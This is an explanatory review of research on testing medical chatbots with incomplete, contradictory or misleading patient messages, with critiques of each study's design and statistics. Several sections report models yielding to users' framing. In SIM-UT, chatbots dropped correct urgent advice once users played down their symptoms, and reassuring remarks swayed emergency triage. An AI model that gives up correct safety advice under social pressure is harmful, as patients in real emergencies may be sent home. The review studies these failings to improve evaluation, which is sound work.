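The researchers then added one relevant fact to one of the two cases without changing whether it was determinable. For example, they gave Patient B's age as 68, which makes the possible total 1 to 3, so the decision still depends on whether the patient has had a stroke. In other versions, they added irrelevant text, such as a sentence about the mother's osteoarthritis. This text was either as long as the relevant fact or long enough to double or quadruple the length of the case. They tested each of these four additions in the determinable case and, separately, in the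 undeterminable case. With the baseline, this made nine conditions and 1,080 pairs in total.

The table shows the share of wrong choices before and after the researchers added a relevant fact to the undeterminable case. The "reasoning" setting lets a model work through a problem before it answers, and the table uses the highest level tested for each model.

| Model | No reasoning: baseline | No reasoning: fact added | Reasoning: baseline | Reasoning: fact added |
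|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 52.5% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2% | 49.2% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5% | 43.3% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.5% | 50.8% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

Random choices would be wrong half the time, so without reasoning the models were not much better than chance, and the added fact raised the error rates of three of them to 50% or slightly above. Reasoning greatly lowered the error rates but did not reliably remove the effect of the added fact. Opus 4.5's errors rose from 15 pairs to 28. GPT-5.5's rose from two to six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

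Adding the fact to the determinable case instead lowered Opus 4.5's error rate with reasoning to 4.2%. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that models tend to favour the case with more relevant facts, which they call "factor coverage bias". Length alone can't explain this, because irrelevant text had the opposite effect. Without reasoning, adding one irrelevant sentence to the determinable case raised Opus 4.5's error rate from 42.5% to 55.8%, as if the sentence had made the case look less complete. With the same sentence and reasoning, the rate was 14.2%, close to the baseline.

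A model could also make the same errors by treating a probable answer as settled, rather than by counting facts. Every relevant fact narrows the range of possible totals, as when Patient B's range shrinks from 1–4 to 1–3. A 68-year-old without heart failure or diabetes is probably below the threshold, since most such people haven't had a stroke. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because filling in a missing item always adds a fact and narrows the range.

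The design has other limits. The model had to choose between two cases, one of which was always determinable, whereas a chatbot usually deals with one patient and can ask questions. Watanabe and colleagues chose pairs partly because comparisons make this kind of bias easier to see, so the effect may be smaller in single cases. The prompt named the scoring system but didn't explain how to check whether a case was determinable, and the researchers expect that explaining this would reduce the bias.

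Scoring rules also come with a complete list of the facts that count, which patients' messages lack. Someone with a sore throat could always have a rare disease that would change the advice, so almost no real message is determinable under the strict definition. To use the idea outside scoring systems, a tester has to limit the missing facts to a fixed list, such as the questions a guideline tells doctors to ask about a sore throat.

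### Filling in the blanks

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test by the same group, used single cases. Eight models had to decide whether a patient met a criterion, with "Unable to determine" as one of the three options. The researchers tested each model only on scoring systems it had explained correctly. With complete information and a simple prompt, every model was right at least 93% of the time. When information was missing but the answer could still be determined, accuracy was between 80% and 100%. When the answer could not be determined, accuracy ranged from 11% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick, because the models often gave a verdict anyway.

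The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to reason step by step and to choose "Unable to determine" if they were unsure. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 64% to 86% on undeterminable cases but dropped from 81% to 62% on determinable ones. Across models and prompts, higher accuracy on one kind of case tended to go with lower accuracy on the other (correlation −0.45). Some models avoided this trade-off, which the paper calls inevitable. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on undeterminable cases and still got every determinable case right, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 57% to 77% with no loss on determinable cases. Each percentage comes from about 30 cases, so small differences mean little.

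A physician classified 125 errors from a version of the test in which the models explained their reasoning. In 102 of them, the model had filled in a missing item with a plausible value, often by treating an unmentioned finding as absent. It is a bad idea to assume that someone who describes a head injury takes no medicines just because they don't mention any, since warfarin would change the advice and asking about it takes one question. The assumption would probably be right, though, and people sensibly make similar ones in most conversations.

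Models make similar assumptions about things they can't see. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026), 73 skin cancer patients practised dressing a mock wound with help from a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 (41.9%) depended on something the written procedure couldn't supply, such as what the patient was holding. The researchers later gave the same questions to language models as text. When asked whether a packet was Vaseline, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that it appeared to be, although it couldn't see the packet. Even when the prompt told models not to guess at what they couldn't see, 47.5% of replies on average contained an error. That figure also includes wrong medical advice and replies that moved on to the next step too early, and it relies on GPT-4o's labels.

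Afrasyab's shortened conversations are closer to ordinary chatbot use because the models could reply freely. Claude Opus 4.8 answered confidently, as if nothing were missing, in 8% of conversations, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. These figures are averages of verdicts by other companies' models. In some conversations a confident answer was fine because the cut had removed nothing important. However, the model judges were lenient, accepting between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted only 52%.

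### Asking for the right fact

A model that notices that information is missing still has to ask for the right fact. MediQ, an early benchmark of this skill from 2024, gives a model incomplete information about a patient and lets it ask for more before it answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a fairly small model answers 60% to 70% of MediQ cases correctly from the initial information alone, so a good score doesn't show that a model asks good questions.

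Their own test addresses this by pairing the same message with different hidden answers. In the head injury example, the tester would remove the sentence about medicines and run the message twice. If the model asked about medicines, the tester would reply "warfarin" in one run and "none" in the other. A model that always recommends hospital would then be right only once. Huang and colleagues also record separately whether a model gathered enough information to determine the answer and whether its final answer was right. This distinguishes a model that fails to get the information it needs from one that gets it but draws the wrong conclusion.

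The clearest results come from logic puzzles, where the researchers could calculate which facts were missing. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, treated fewer than 1% of the incomplete puzzles as complete. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right two facts in more than 40% of puzzles, or the right three in more than 20%. Telling the models the number of missing facts helped only a little.

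A bad first question did little harm if the second was useful. Huang and colleagues compared runs in which the first question was useful with runs in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the shares of runs that ended with enough information differed by at most five percentage points.

These figures may not carry over to medicine, where the model isn't given a list of possible questions. The medical part of the test uses decision pathways from guidelines and textbooks, and another language model supplies the patient's answers. In the pathway for pelvic pain, for example, the doctor must first find out whether the pain is acute or chronic, because this determines which examination comes next. Models gave correct final answers more often when they asked questions in the right order, even among runs in which they had obtained all the necessary facts.

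Huang and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the order itself. But a model that has learned the pathway is likely both to request information in the right order and to reach the right answer, so the order may only be a sign of that learning. A tester could check by giving a model the same facts in different orders and comparing its answers.

### Clarifying questions as a remedy

One remedy for models that assume too much is to make them ask questions. Researchers at Google tried this in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025). They tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask about the user's situation and called it the Wayfinding AI. In a randomised, blinded study, 130 adults in the United States discussed a health question of their own with both the Wayfinding AI and the ordinary model. In the conversations that participants shared, the Wayfinding AI's first reply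 contained a clarifying question 88% of the time, compared with 8% for the ordinary model.

Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, and they preferred its questions. When they compared it directly with the ordinary model, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which they would choose next time. The study collected opinions and didn't measure whether the advice was correct or whether anyone's health improved. The layout may also have influenced the ratings, because only the Wayfinding AI showed its best current answer in a separate column.

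Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*. They note that prompting models to ask questions did not consistently improve the models' results on MediQ. Their system therefore chooses questions using a knowledge graph (a database of links between symptoms and diseases) instead of leaving the choice to the model that writes the answer. It looks up the patient's symptoms in the graph, lists the diagnoses that fit, and asks about a symptom that would distinguish between them. It adds the patient's reply to the message and repeats these steps until it has enough information to support an answer or can't make further progress.

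The researchers hid about half of the symptoms in 1,034 computer-generated patient records and tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models named the exact diagnosis in 0.6% to 11.0% of cases when they answered directly, and in 57.7% to 71.1% with clarifying questions. Rephrasing the message without adding information helped very little, as expected if the problem was missing facts rather than unclear wording.

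This gain seems overstated, though. A program that answered "viral sinusitis" every time would have been right in 29% of cases, far more often than any of the models that answered directly. Those models often chose the right kind of illness but not the exact diagnosis in the records, and the graph may have steered them towards the names the records use. Accuracy for the broad category of illness is probably a better measure. It rose from 75–84% to 89–91%, a gain of 5 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. The simulated patients also answered every question from a complete record, while a real patient may not know the answer.

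A second test asked whether a person could safely eat a particular food but left out the health condition that determined the answer. The table shows how many of the 186 unsafe foods each model wrongly approved.

| Model | Answering directly | After clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 14 |
| Mistral Large | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 26 |

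Gemini 3.1 Pro approved five times as many unsafe foods after the questions, although its overall accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.3%. Before the questions, it was cautious and rejected many safe foods as well as unsafe ones. Afterwards, it rejected fewer of both. For someone with a food allergy, approving an unsafe food is much worse than rejecting a safe one, so the model became more dangerous even though its accuracy rose. Testers who evaluate clarifying questions should therefore count undertriage and overtriage separately, before and after the questions.

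### The cost of asking too much

Asking questions makes conversations longer. In the Google study, conversations with the Wayfinding AI lasted an average of 4.5 turns, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary model. The difference was larger when people wanted to know the cause of their symptoms, with averages of 5.0 and 3.3 turns. In an earlier round of interviews, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and someone in pain may be less patient. If 5% of the remaining users gave up at each of five questions, 23% would leave before getting any advice.

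People may also overlook the questions. In the second round of interviews, the chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues designed the two-column layout partly to solve this problem. A test that only checks whether a reply contains the right question would miss the problem, so the tester should also note where the question appears and whether the advice is safe for a patient who ignores the question.

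A reply can deal with a missing fact without asking for it. In the wound-care study, a medical professional and another researcher wrote reference replies to all 171 of the patients' questions, including 11 that the patients had resolved themselves. Only four replies asked for clarification, while 36 described something so that the patient could identify it. For instance, when a patient asked whether an object was the tape, the reply described what the tape looks like. Another five gave a condition to check, such as the dressing completely covering the wound.

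Telling the man with the head injury to go to hospital if he takes a blood thinner works in the same way. This advice depends on him knowing that his medicine is a blood thinner, so asking what medicines he takes is still better if he is likely to answer. For the patient with chest tightness, advice to call an ambulance has to come before any question.

Determinability suggests that a model should stop asking questions once no remaining answer could change its advice. A test of whether the model does stop needs both determinable and undeterminable cases, and should count a question as an error if it delays advice the model could already have given. Otherwise, a model that responds to every message with a question will get full marks.

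## Adding contradictions and misleading statements

A patient's message can also include contradictory or misleading statements. The man with the head injury might say he takes warfarin and then write that he takes no medicines, or add that his wife thinks he is making a fuss. The original facts remain in the message, so the test shows how much the added statement affects the model's recommendation.

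### Four edits and the right responses

| Edit | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts in the record conflict | The medicine list includes warfarin, but a clinic letter says "no regular medicines" | Point out the conflict, ask which is right, and advise hospital until the patient settles it |
| The patient's harmless explanation conflicts with the symptoms | "This dry cough must be left over from a virus. I get tired on the stairs, and my leg swelled up after a long flight." | Explain why the symptoms don't fit, and advise urgent assessment for a blood clot in the lungs |
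| A relative or friend is reassuring | "My wife says it's nothing", added to the head injury message | The same advice as for the baseline |
| A claim is false, or a finding is invented | "I've read that a head injury is harmless if you didn't pass out", or "My Trellick score was normal" (no such test exists) | Correct the claim, or tell the patient that the test is unfamiliar, and give the same advice as for the baseline |

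Some remarks by relatives contain medical information. "My wife says it's nothing" is an opinion, but "My wife says I keep asking the same question" describes a possible sign of brain injury. Even an opinion deserves some weight if the wife is a doctor who has just examined the patient. An edit meant to preserve the prompt's medical content should therefore give only the opinion of someone with no stated medical training.

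*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that a model doing triage needs to be confident that it has ruled out the dangerous causes, not just confident in the most likely diagnosis. The wife's remark doesn't rule out any of those causes, so it shouldn't change the advice. The paper also argues that models tend to accept the user's framing and give most weight to whatever came last. It cites evidence that making a model warmer can increase its errors, especially when the user is distressed.

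### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the best-known test of such remarks on ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers presented each of these 60 vignettes in all 16 combinations of four factors: a remark by friends or family, an obstacle to getting care, race (Black or white) and sex. They ran each of the 960 prompts only once, in a new conversation, so they did not directly measure how much responses to the same prompt vary.

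In the 30 vignettes with a single correct level, the remarks had no significant effect on undertriage. In the 30 borderline vignettes, where two neighbouring levels were acceptable, the recommendation changed in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. The 8 changes roughly indicate how often recommendations changed for other reasons, including noise, so the remarks added about 24 changes, or 10 percentage points.

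The abstract describes these as remarks that minimised symptoms and reports that most changes were towards less urgent care. The majority was small, at 21 of all 40 changes. Eight of the 40 occurred without a remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 changes with a remark were towards less urgent care. According to the methods section, the remarks were either false reassurance ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or false alarm. If a substantial share were false alarms, we would expect an even split from a model that follows both kinds. Separate counts would show how much reassurance alone lowers urgency, and someone may be able to produce them from the published data.

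In 30 of the 32 changes, the new recommendation was still acceptable to the physicians.

### Why the odds ratio is 11.7

Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 for the remarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The raw counts give a much smaller figure:

$$\frac{32/208}{8/232}\approx 4.5$$

The two figures differ because the researchers used a regression that gives each vignette its own baseline tendency to change. The regression estimates how much a remark raises the odds of a change within a given vignette, while the raw figure pools all the vignettes. The gap can be large if a few vignettes change often and the rest almost never do.

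Suppose that responses change in only six of the 30 borderline vignettes. Each vignette has eight responses with a remark and eight without, so these six have 48 of each. Without a remark, 8 of the 48 change, so the odds are 8/40, or 0.2. With a remark, 32 of the 48 change, so the odds are 32/16, or 2. The odds ratio within these vignettes is 10. Pooling them with the other 24 vignettes adds 192 unchanged responses to each group and lowers the odds ratio to 4.5, although the remarks have the same effect.

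Both figures are legitimate, but the counts are plainer: changes were four times as common with a remark.

### Emergencies, test results and demographic details

ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency. The table covers the 30 vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| B: appointment within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
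| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health undertriaged the emergency in 33 of 64 responses, or 51.6%. This figure, which most news reports led with, rests on only two scenarios. The worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the rest. In a supplementary test of stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, none of the 128 responses undertriaged the emergency. Pooled, the two sets give 33 of 192, or 17%, so the 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises textbook emergencies but has trouble when the urgency depends on how an illness will develop.

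Objective findings raised accuracy on these 30 vignettes from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly by reducing overtriage. Among patients who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health sent 95.3% to a doctor when the findings were missing and 34.4% when they were included. For example, a negative test for a bacterial throat infection led it to tell someone with a sore throat to stay at home.

In emergencies, undertriage rose slightly when the prompt included objective findings, from 15 to 18 of 32 responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It fell from 15 to 13 of 16 for the asthma attack but rose from 0 to 5 of 16 for ketoacidosis. In one of those five responses, ChatGPT Health described the patient's potassium and creatinine levels as "reassuring". Both were normal, but ketoacidosis is an emergency even when they are. Accurate findings can therefore mislead a model in the same way as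 a relative's remark.

In the clearest example, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis line banner in all 16 responses when the prompt gave no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests, which do not measure suicide risk. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes.

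Of the eight planned comparisons, only the effect of remarks on borderline cases was significant. Undertriage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but these rates reflect only 19 and 16 undertriaged responses. The data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less undertriage for Black patients to 14 points more, so they don't contradict the demographic effects found in other models. In the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health undertriaged Black patients in 4 of 8 responses and white patients in 1 of 8, but chance alone would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time. Results for sex were similar to those for race. For obstacles such as lack of insurance or transport, the odds ratio for undertriage was 0.51, with an interval from 0.13 to 1.95, so obstacles might have halved the odds of undertriage, doubled them or had no effect.

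### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold and gave a misleading picture of its performance. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company told CNBC that ChatGPT Health is meant for ongoing conversations, in which users can ask follow-up questions and add context.

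The objection has some merit, because the prompt required a letter as the answer and left no room for questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users leave things out, so results with incomplete messages are unlikely to be better. But a chatbot that asks good questions can recover some of what users omit. Neither side offers data on ChatGPT Health that would show which effect is larger.

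### A replication in four formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* gives a partial answer. Its first study, described earlier, used newly written cases and found higher accuracy with natural messages. Its second study used the 60 original vignettes, in the version with a white male patient and no remark or obstacle. The researchers could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, where they are based, so they tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

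| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, choice of letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, choice of letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | Not in the main comparison |

This time, patient-style messages with free-text answers did slightly worse than the original prompt, and the best format combined patient-style wording with a forced choice. The forced choice is therefore not a simple explanation for ChatGPT Health's errors. ChatGPT Health was 80.0% accurate on the same 60 prompts, about the same as the six models. It undertriaged one of the four emergencies in this condition, so the comparable undertriage rate is 25%, not 51.6%.

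The undertriage rate in free text was 50%, but every undertriaged answer recommended care the same day. The two language models acting as judges scored these answers as level C because level D means going to the emergency department now. The scale has no level for seeing a doctor today, although that advice is considerably safer than advice to see one within 48 hours. 60% of the free-text answers also made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. The reply "Go to hospital if you can't finish a sentence" might be good advice for someone with asthma, but the scale has no level for conditional advice.

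Forcing a model to choose a lettered answer can greatly change its recommendation in individual cases. When the researchers gave models a newly written asthma case 25 times in each format, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it answered in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it with letters but always did in free text, while both Claude models were right every time in both formats. A tester who finds a serious failure with a forced choice should therefore repeat the case in free text before concluding that a patient would get the same advice. Neither format tests OpenAI's claim about longer conversations, because the models received only one message.

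The ChatGPT Health prompt also asked for a confidence rating, but such ratings may not reveal wrong answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used the same four levels and collected 1,665 confidence ratings. Of these, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies the chatbots undertriaged.

### Remarks in clear emergencies

The replication also tested two models on all 16 conditions of the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes without objective findings, using the original prompts. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

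| Model | Asthma, no remark | Asthma, remark | Ketoacidosis, no remark | Ketoacidosis, remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The remark cut Claude Opus 4.6's correct answers on ketoacidosis from eight to one. Each condition ran only once, but that drop is far too large to be resampling noise. This is stronger evidence of dangerous anchoring (giving too much weight to a suggestive remark) than the 11.7 from ChatGPT Health, because these patients needed emergency care and a less urgent answer was wrong.

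It also shows that the lack of a significant effect in ChatGPT Health's clear cases doesn't generalize to other models. ChatGPT Health had little room to show an effect on the asthma vignettes, because it was usually wrong even without a reassuring remark. To measure the harm done by reassurance, a tester needs emergencies that the model normally gets right.

### Patients who play down their symptoms

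Patients can also talk a model out of correct advice it has already given. In *SIM-UT*, simulated users described emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy or suspected meningitis in a child, and the triage chatbots recognised the danger. When the users played down the symptoms without adding any clinical information, the chatbots lowered the urgency in the next reply and closed the conversation. In the version for Kenya, the chatbot initially kept to its advice in only 2 of 9 scenarios.

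A single-message test would miss this failure. To reproduce it, the tester lets the model answer the baseline message and then sends a second message such as "It's probably not that bad." The second message must not add a new fact. "The bleeding has stopped", for example, might justify changing the advice, though probably not ending the conversation.

In *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2025) tested whether models notice when a patient's explanation doesn't fit the symptoms. They wrote four messages, including a longer version of the dry cough example above. In another, a patient whose heartburn improves with medicine asks if it is gastritis, but also reports weight loss and food sticking on the way down, which are warning signs of cancer of the gullet. Two doctors scored each answer from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). The total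 scores out of 16 were 1 for DeepSeek 3.1, 3 for Qwen3-Max, 4 for Gemini 2.5 and 7 for GPT-4o. On the heartburn message, GPT-4o did not warn that the symptoms were urgent.

These scores are hard to interpret. Long-winded answers lost between one and three points even if they were correct, so a score of 2 could mean a missed contradiction or a wordy answer. Four messages is also a small sample. More importantly, the prompt told the models to "identify any contradictions", which patients don't do, so the test shows whether models can find contradictions when told to look for them.

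In another message from the same study, which lacked that instruction, a patient with signs of a blocked bowel asked whether gallstones or high blood pressure was to blame. Three models did well, with a score of 1, but Gemini 2.5 got the worst possible score. The cases differ too much to attribute these results to the missing instruction. A simple test would be to run the same message with and without it.

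The statements in these messages also don't strictly contradict each other. One patient has good blood pressure readings at home but snores and stops breathing in his sleep. Both facts can be true, because his blood pressure may rise only at night. The symptoms undermine his belief that all is well, so the messages test how a model responds to a benign self-diagnosis. They show little about how it handles two facts that can't both be true.

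### False claims

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, inserted false health claims before 300 questions. They took the claims from collections of misinformation, mostly about COVID-19, and added a note to each saying that the evidence did not support it. They tested four small models (Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano), and average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.2%. Replacing medical terms with everyday ones lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

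The table shows the change in percentage points for each task.

| Task | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | −1 | −11 | +2 | −4 |
| Questions about research findings | −3 | −10 | −1 | −9 |
| Judging whether a tweet favours COVID-19 vaccines | −3 | −16 | −19 | −11 |

The largest losses were on classifying tweets, which involves no medical advice. In the example that Zhao and Yang print, a false claim that natural immunity is always better than immunity from a vaccine precedes a tweet that begins "If this holds up, it would be so much better than expected". All four models then failed to recognise the tweet as favourable. But the claim gave "this" something new to refer to, so a human reader might have made the same mistake. On exam questions, which are closer to clinical advice, the average loss was 3.5 points, and most of it came from Mistral.

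Many of the claims also had little to do with the question, because software matched claims to questions by shared words. For example, a claim about intensive care preceded a question about whether men and women survive lung cancer surgery equally well, and three models changed their answer from "yes" to "maybe". This shows that irrelevant text can change a model's answer, but a false claim that bears directly on the decision would better test the model's susceptibility to misinformation.

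Zhao and Yang report that the confidence intervals with and without the claims do not overlap, but in their table they overlap for every model except Mistral. The effect may still be real for the other models, because each model answered the same questions in both conditions and a paired comparison would be more sensitive than checking for overlap.

### Invented details

A tester can also mention something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up syndrome or blood test, and see whether the model treats it as real. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested five models on orthodontics and used this method in 45 of their 100 questions. The advantage is that the tester knows the reference answer from the start, because any detail the model gives about the invented thing must be unfounded.

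Allaf and Ozcan also grade the errors by their likely consequences. A made-up reference wastes a clinician's time, while a made-up treatment protocol could harm a patient. Counting fabrications without grading them can make a model that invents protocols look no worse than one that invents references. In the head injury example, a model that explains what a Trellick score measures has made something up, but the error is far more harmful if the model also tells the man that his normal score means he can stay at home.

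The test needs real but rare names as well as invented ones. Otherwise, a model that says every name it doesn't recognise is fake would get full marks, even though it would also say this about a drug approved last month. It is safer for the model to say it doesn't recognise the name and ask where the patient heard it.

### Conflicting documents

Many medical systems look up documents and include them in the prompt, an approach known as retrieval-augmented generation. The documents may disagree, for example because newer research has overturned older findings. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how such disagreements affect answers to six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as what it is for and how to take it. The reference answers came from official Australian leaflets, and the retrieved documents were summaries of research papers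 published between 1975 and 2025.

The researchers gave the models five summaries per question, chosen in one of three ways: those most similar to the question (favoring variety and recent dates), those that contradicted the others most, or those that contradicted the others least. They scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Model | Most similar | Most contradictory | Least contradictory |
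|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.151 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.140 |

Javadi and colleagues state that contradictory documents lowered the score by 18.2% on average, but the figures in their table give about 12%. Even 12% overstates the effect of contradiction, because the score fell by about 9% with the least contradictory documents. That loss probably occurred because both the most and least contradictory sets were less relevant to the question than the most similar documents. The score was around 4% lower with the most contradictory set than with the least contradictory one, which is a fairer estimate of the effect of contradiction.

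Even this small difference may not mean the answers were worse, because the number of words shared with the leaflet is a poor measure of correctness. Telling the reader that the studies disagreed would often be the right response, but such an answer might share fewer words with the leaflet.

### Conflicts within one patient's record

None of these tests puts two incompatible facts into the same patient's record, so they offer very little evidence on how models handle the first edit in the table. Conflicting research papers are a different problem, because two papers can disagree without either being a mistake, while a record that lists a patient as both taking and not taking warfarin must contain an error. The contradiction probes also differ, because they pair a patient's opinion with symptoms that contradict it.

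Building such a test mostly means choosing the right conflict. If the medicine list is from January and a clinic letter from June records that the doctor stopped warfarin, the two documents don't conflict, because the letter updates the list. The tester should give both documents the same date or leave the dates out. Other conflicts are real but don't affect the decision. If the man has also vomited repeatedly since the injury, he needs to go to hospital whether or not he takes warfarin, so the model can advise him at once without resolving the conflict.

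The order of the facts also matters if models give most weight to what came last, so half the prompts should mention warfarin first and half should mention it last. A model that recommends hospital only when warfarin comes last is following the latest statement without detecting the conflict. For each answer, the tester can record separately whether it mentions the conflict and whether its advice is safe under both versions of the facts. An answer might do only one of these, and safe advice matters more to the patient.

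### Warning the model

An obvious remedy is to warn the model that a message may contain false or misleading statements. Zhao and Yang attached such warnings to their false claims, and accuracy still fell by 7.2 points, so the warnings did not fully protect these small models. They may still have limited the drop, but the researchers never tested the claims without them.

The results of *SIM-UT* are more encouraging. After the developers revised the Kenyan chatbot, it kept to its urgent advice in all nine scenarios, whether it ran on ChatGPT or MedGemma. Adding explicit rules to the prompt was necessary but did not fix everything, because several failures came from the software that directs the conversation. The developers made several changes, so the improvement can't be credited to the rules alone. New scenarios would also be a harder test than the nine that exposed the problem.

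Developers could also tell the model how a patient tends to describe symptoms. *BayesBench* (2026) simulates patients who report their symptoms accurately, exaggerate them, play them down or insist on their own diagnosis. Several of the medium-sized and large models made fewer errors in judging urgency when they were given their own inference about the patient's style. This seems more promising than a general warning, since patients who exaggerate and patients who play down their symptoms call for opposite corrections. But it would backfire if the model wrongly decided that a frightened patient was exaggerating.

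A fair test of any warning needs four versions of each case, covering every combination of with or without the misleading statement and with or without the warning. Comparing the two versions without the statement shows whether the warning itself changes the advice, for example by making the model send everyone to hospital. The test should also include true statements by relatives. If the man's wife reports that he has been confused since the injury, a model that has learned to disregard relatives could miss the most important sign in the message.

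## Checking the edits against physicians' judgment

A changed recommendation counts as an error only if the edit left the medical content unchanged, so a tester needs people with medical training to confirm that it did. Physicians can also answer the edited messages themselves, which shows how much doctors' advice would change after the same edit.

### When tone carries medical information

The edits to the warfarin message showed that "really" can make a symptom sound more severe and "maybe" can make it sound doubtful. MedPerturb, by Gourabathina and colleagues, includes a clear example. A 58-year-old woman on chemotherapy writes that she feels lightheaded and almost passed out when she got out of bed, but her husband caught her. She takes insulin and a blood pressure drug, either of which could be the cause. Llama-3-8B produced two new versions of her message.

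| | Hedged version | Emphatic version |
|---|---|---|
| The near-faint | She thinks she "might have" almost passed out | She almost passed out |
| New statements | It "could be nothing"; low blood pressure is a possible cause | She is "totally freaked out" and "seriously worried" |
| New question | Should she drink some water or rest? | Should she go to the emergency room? |

The hedged version makes the near-faint itself uncertain and adds false reassurance, which belongs in a different test. It is also 94 words long, compared with 30 for the original. If a model gives this woman less urgent advice, the new statements may be the reason.

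*Sense and Sensitivity* used GPT-4o to write its edits and gave it stricter instructions, such as a limit of one or two intensifiers per sentence. In one example, the emphatic version differs from the original post only by the word "really". But the paper also instructed GPT-4o to "emphasize symptoms slightly" and to make patients sound slightly uncertain about their symptoms, so some change in the reported severity or certainty was part of the design.

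### A checking procedure

A tester can catch most such problems in four steps before running any model.

1. Compare the clinical facts automatically. For both versions, list the symptoms, their timing and severity, medicines, test results, past illnesses, anything the patient denies, and the question the patient asks. A program can flag every changed number, drug name, negation, severity word and hedge, and every new sentence.
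2. Ask clinicians to review the messages blind. One group reads a single version of each case, without knowing whether it is the original, and rates how severe and how certain the symptoms sound. A second group sees both versions, unlabelled and in random order, and marks any difference that could matter medically.
3. Apply rejection rules written beforehand. For example, reject an edit if it adds, removes or alters a clinical fact, if the severity ratings differ by more than they do between two readings of the original, or if a reviewer marks a difference that could change the advice.
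4. Set a separate reference answer for each content-changing edit. The clinicians who set it should see only the edited version, so that the original answer doesn't influence them.

A rejected edit can still be useful as a content-changing edit with its own reference answer.

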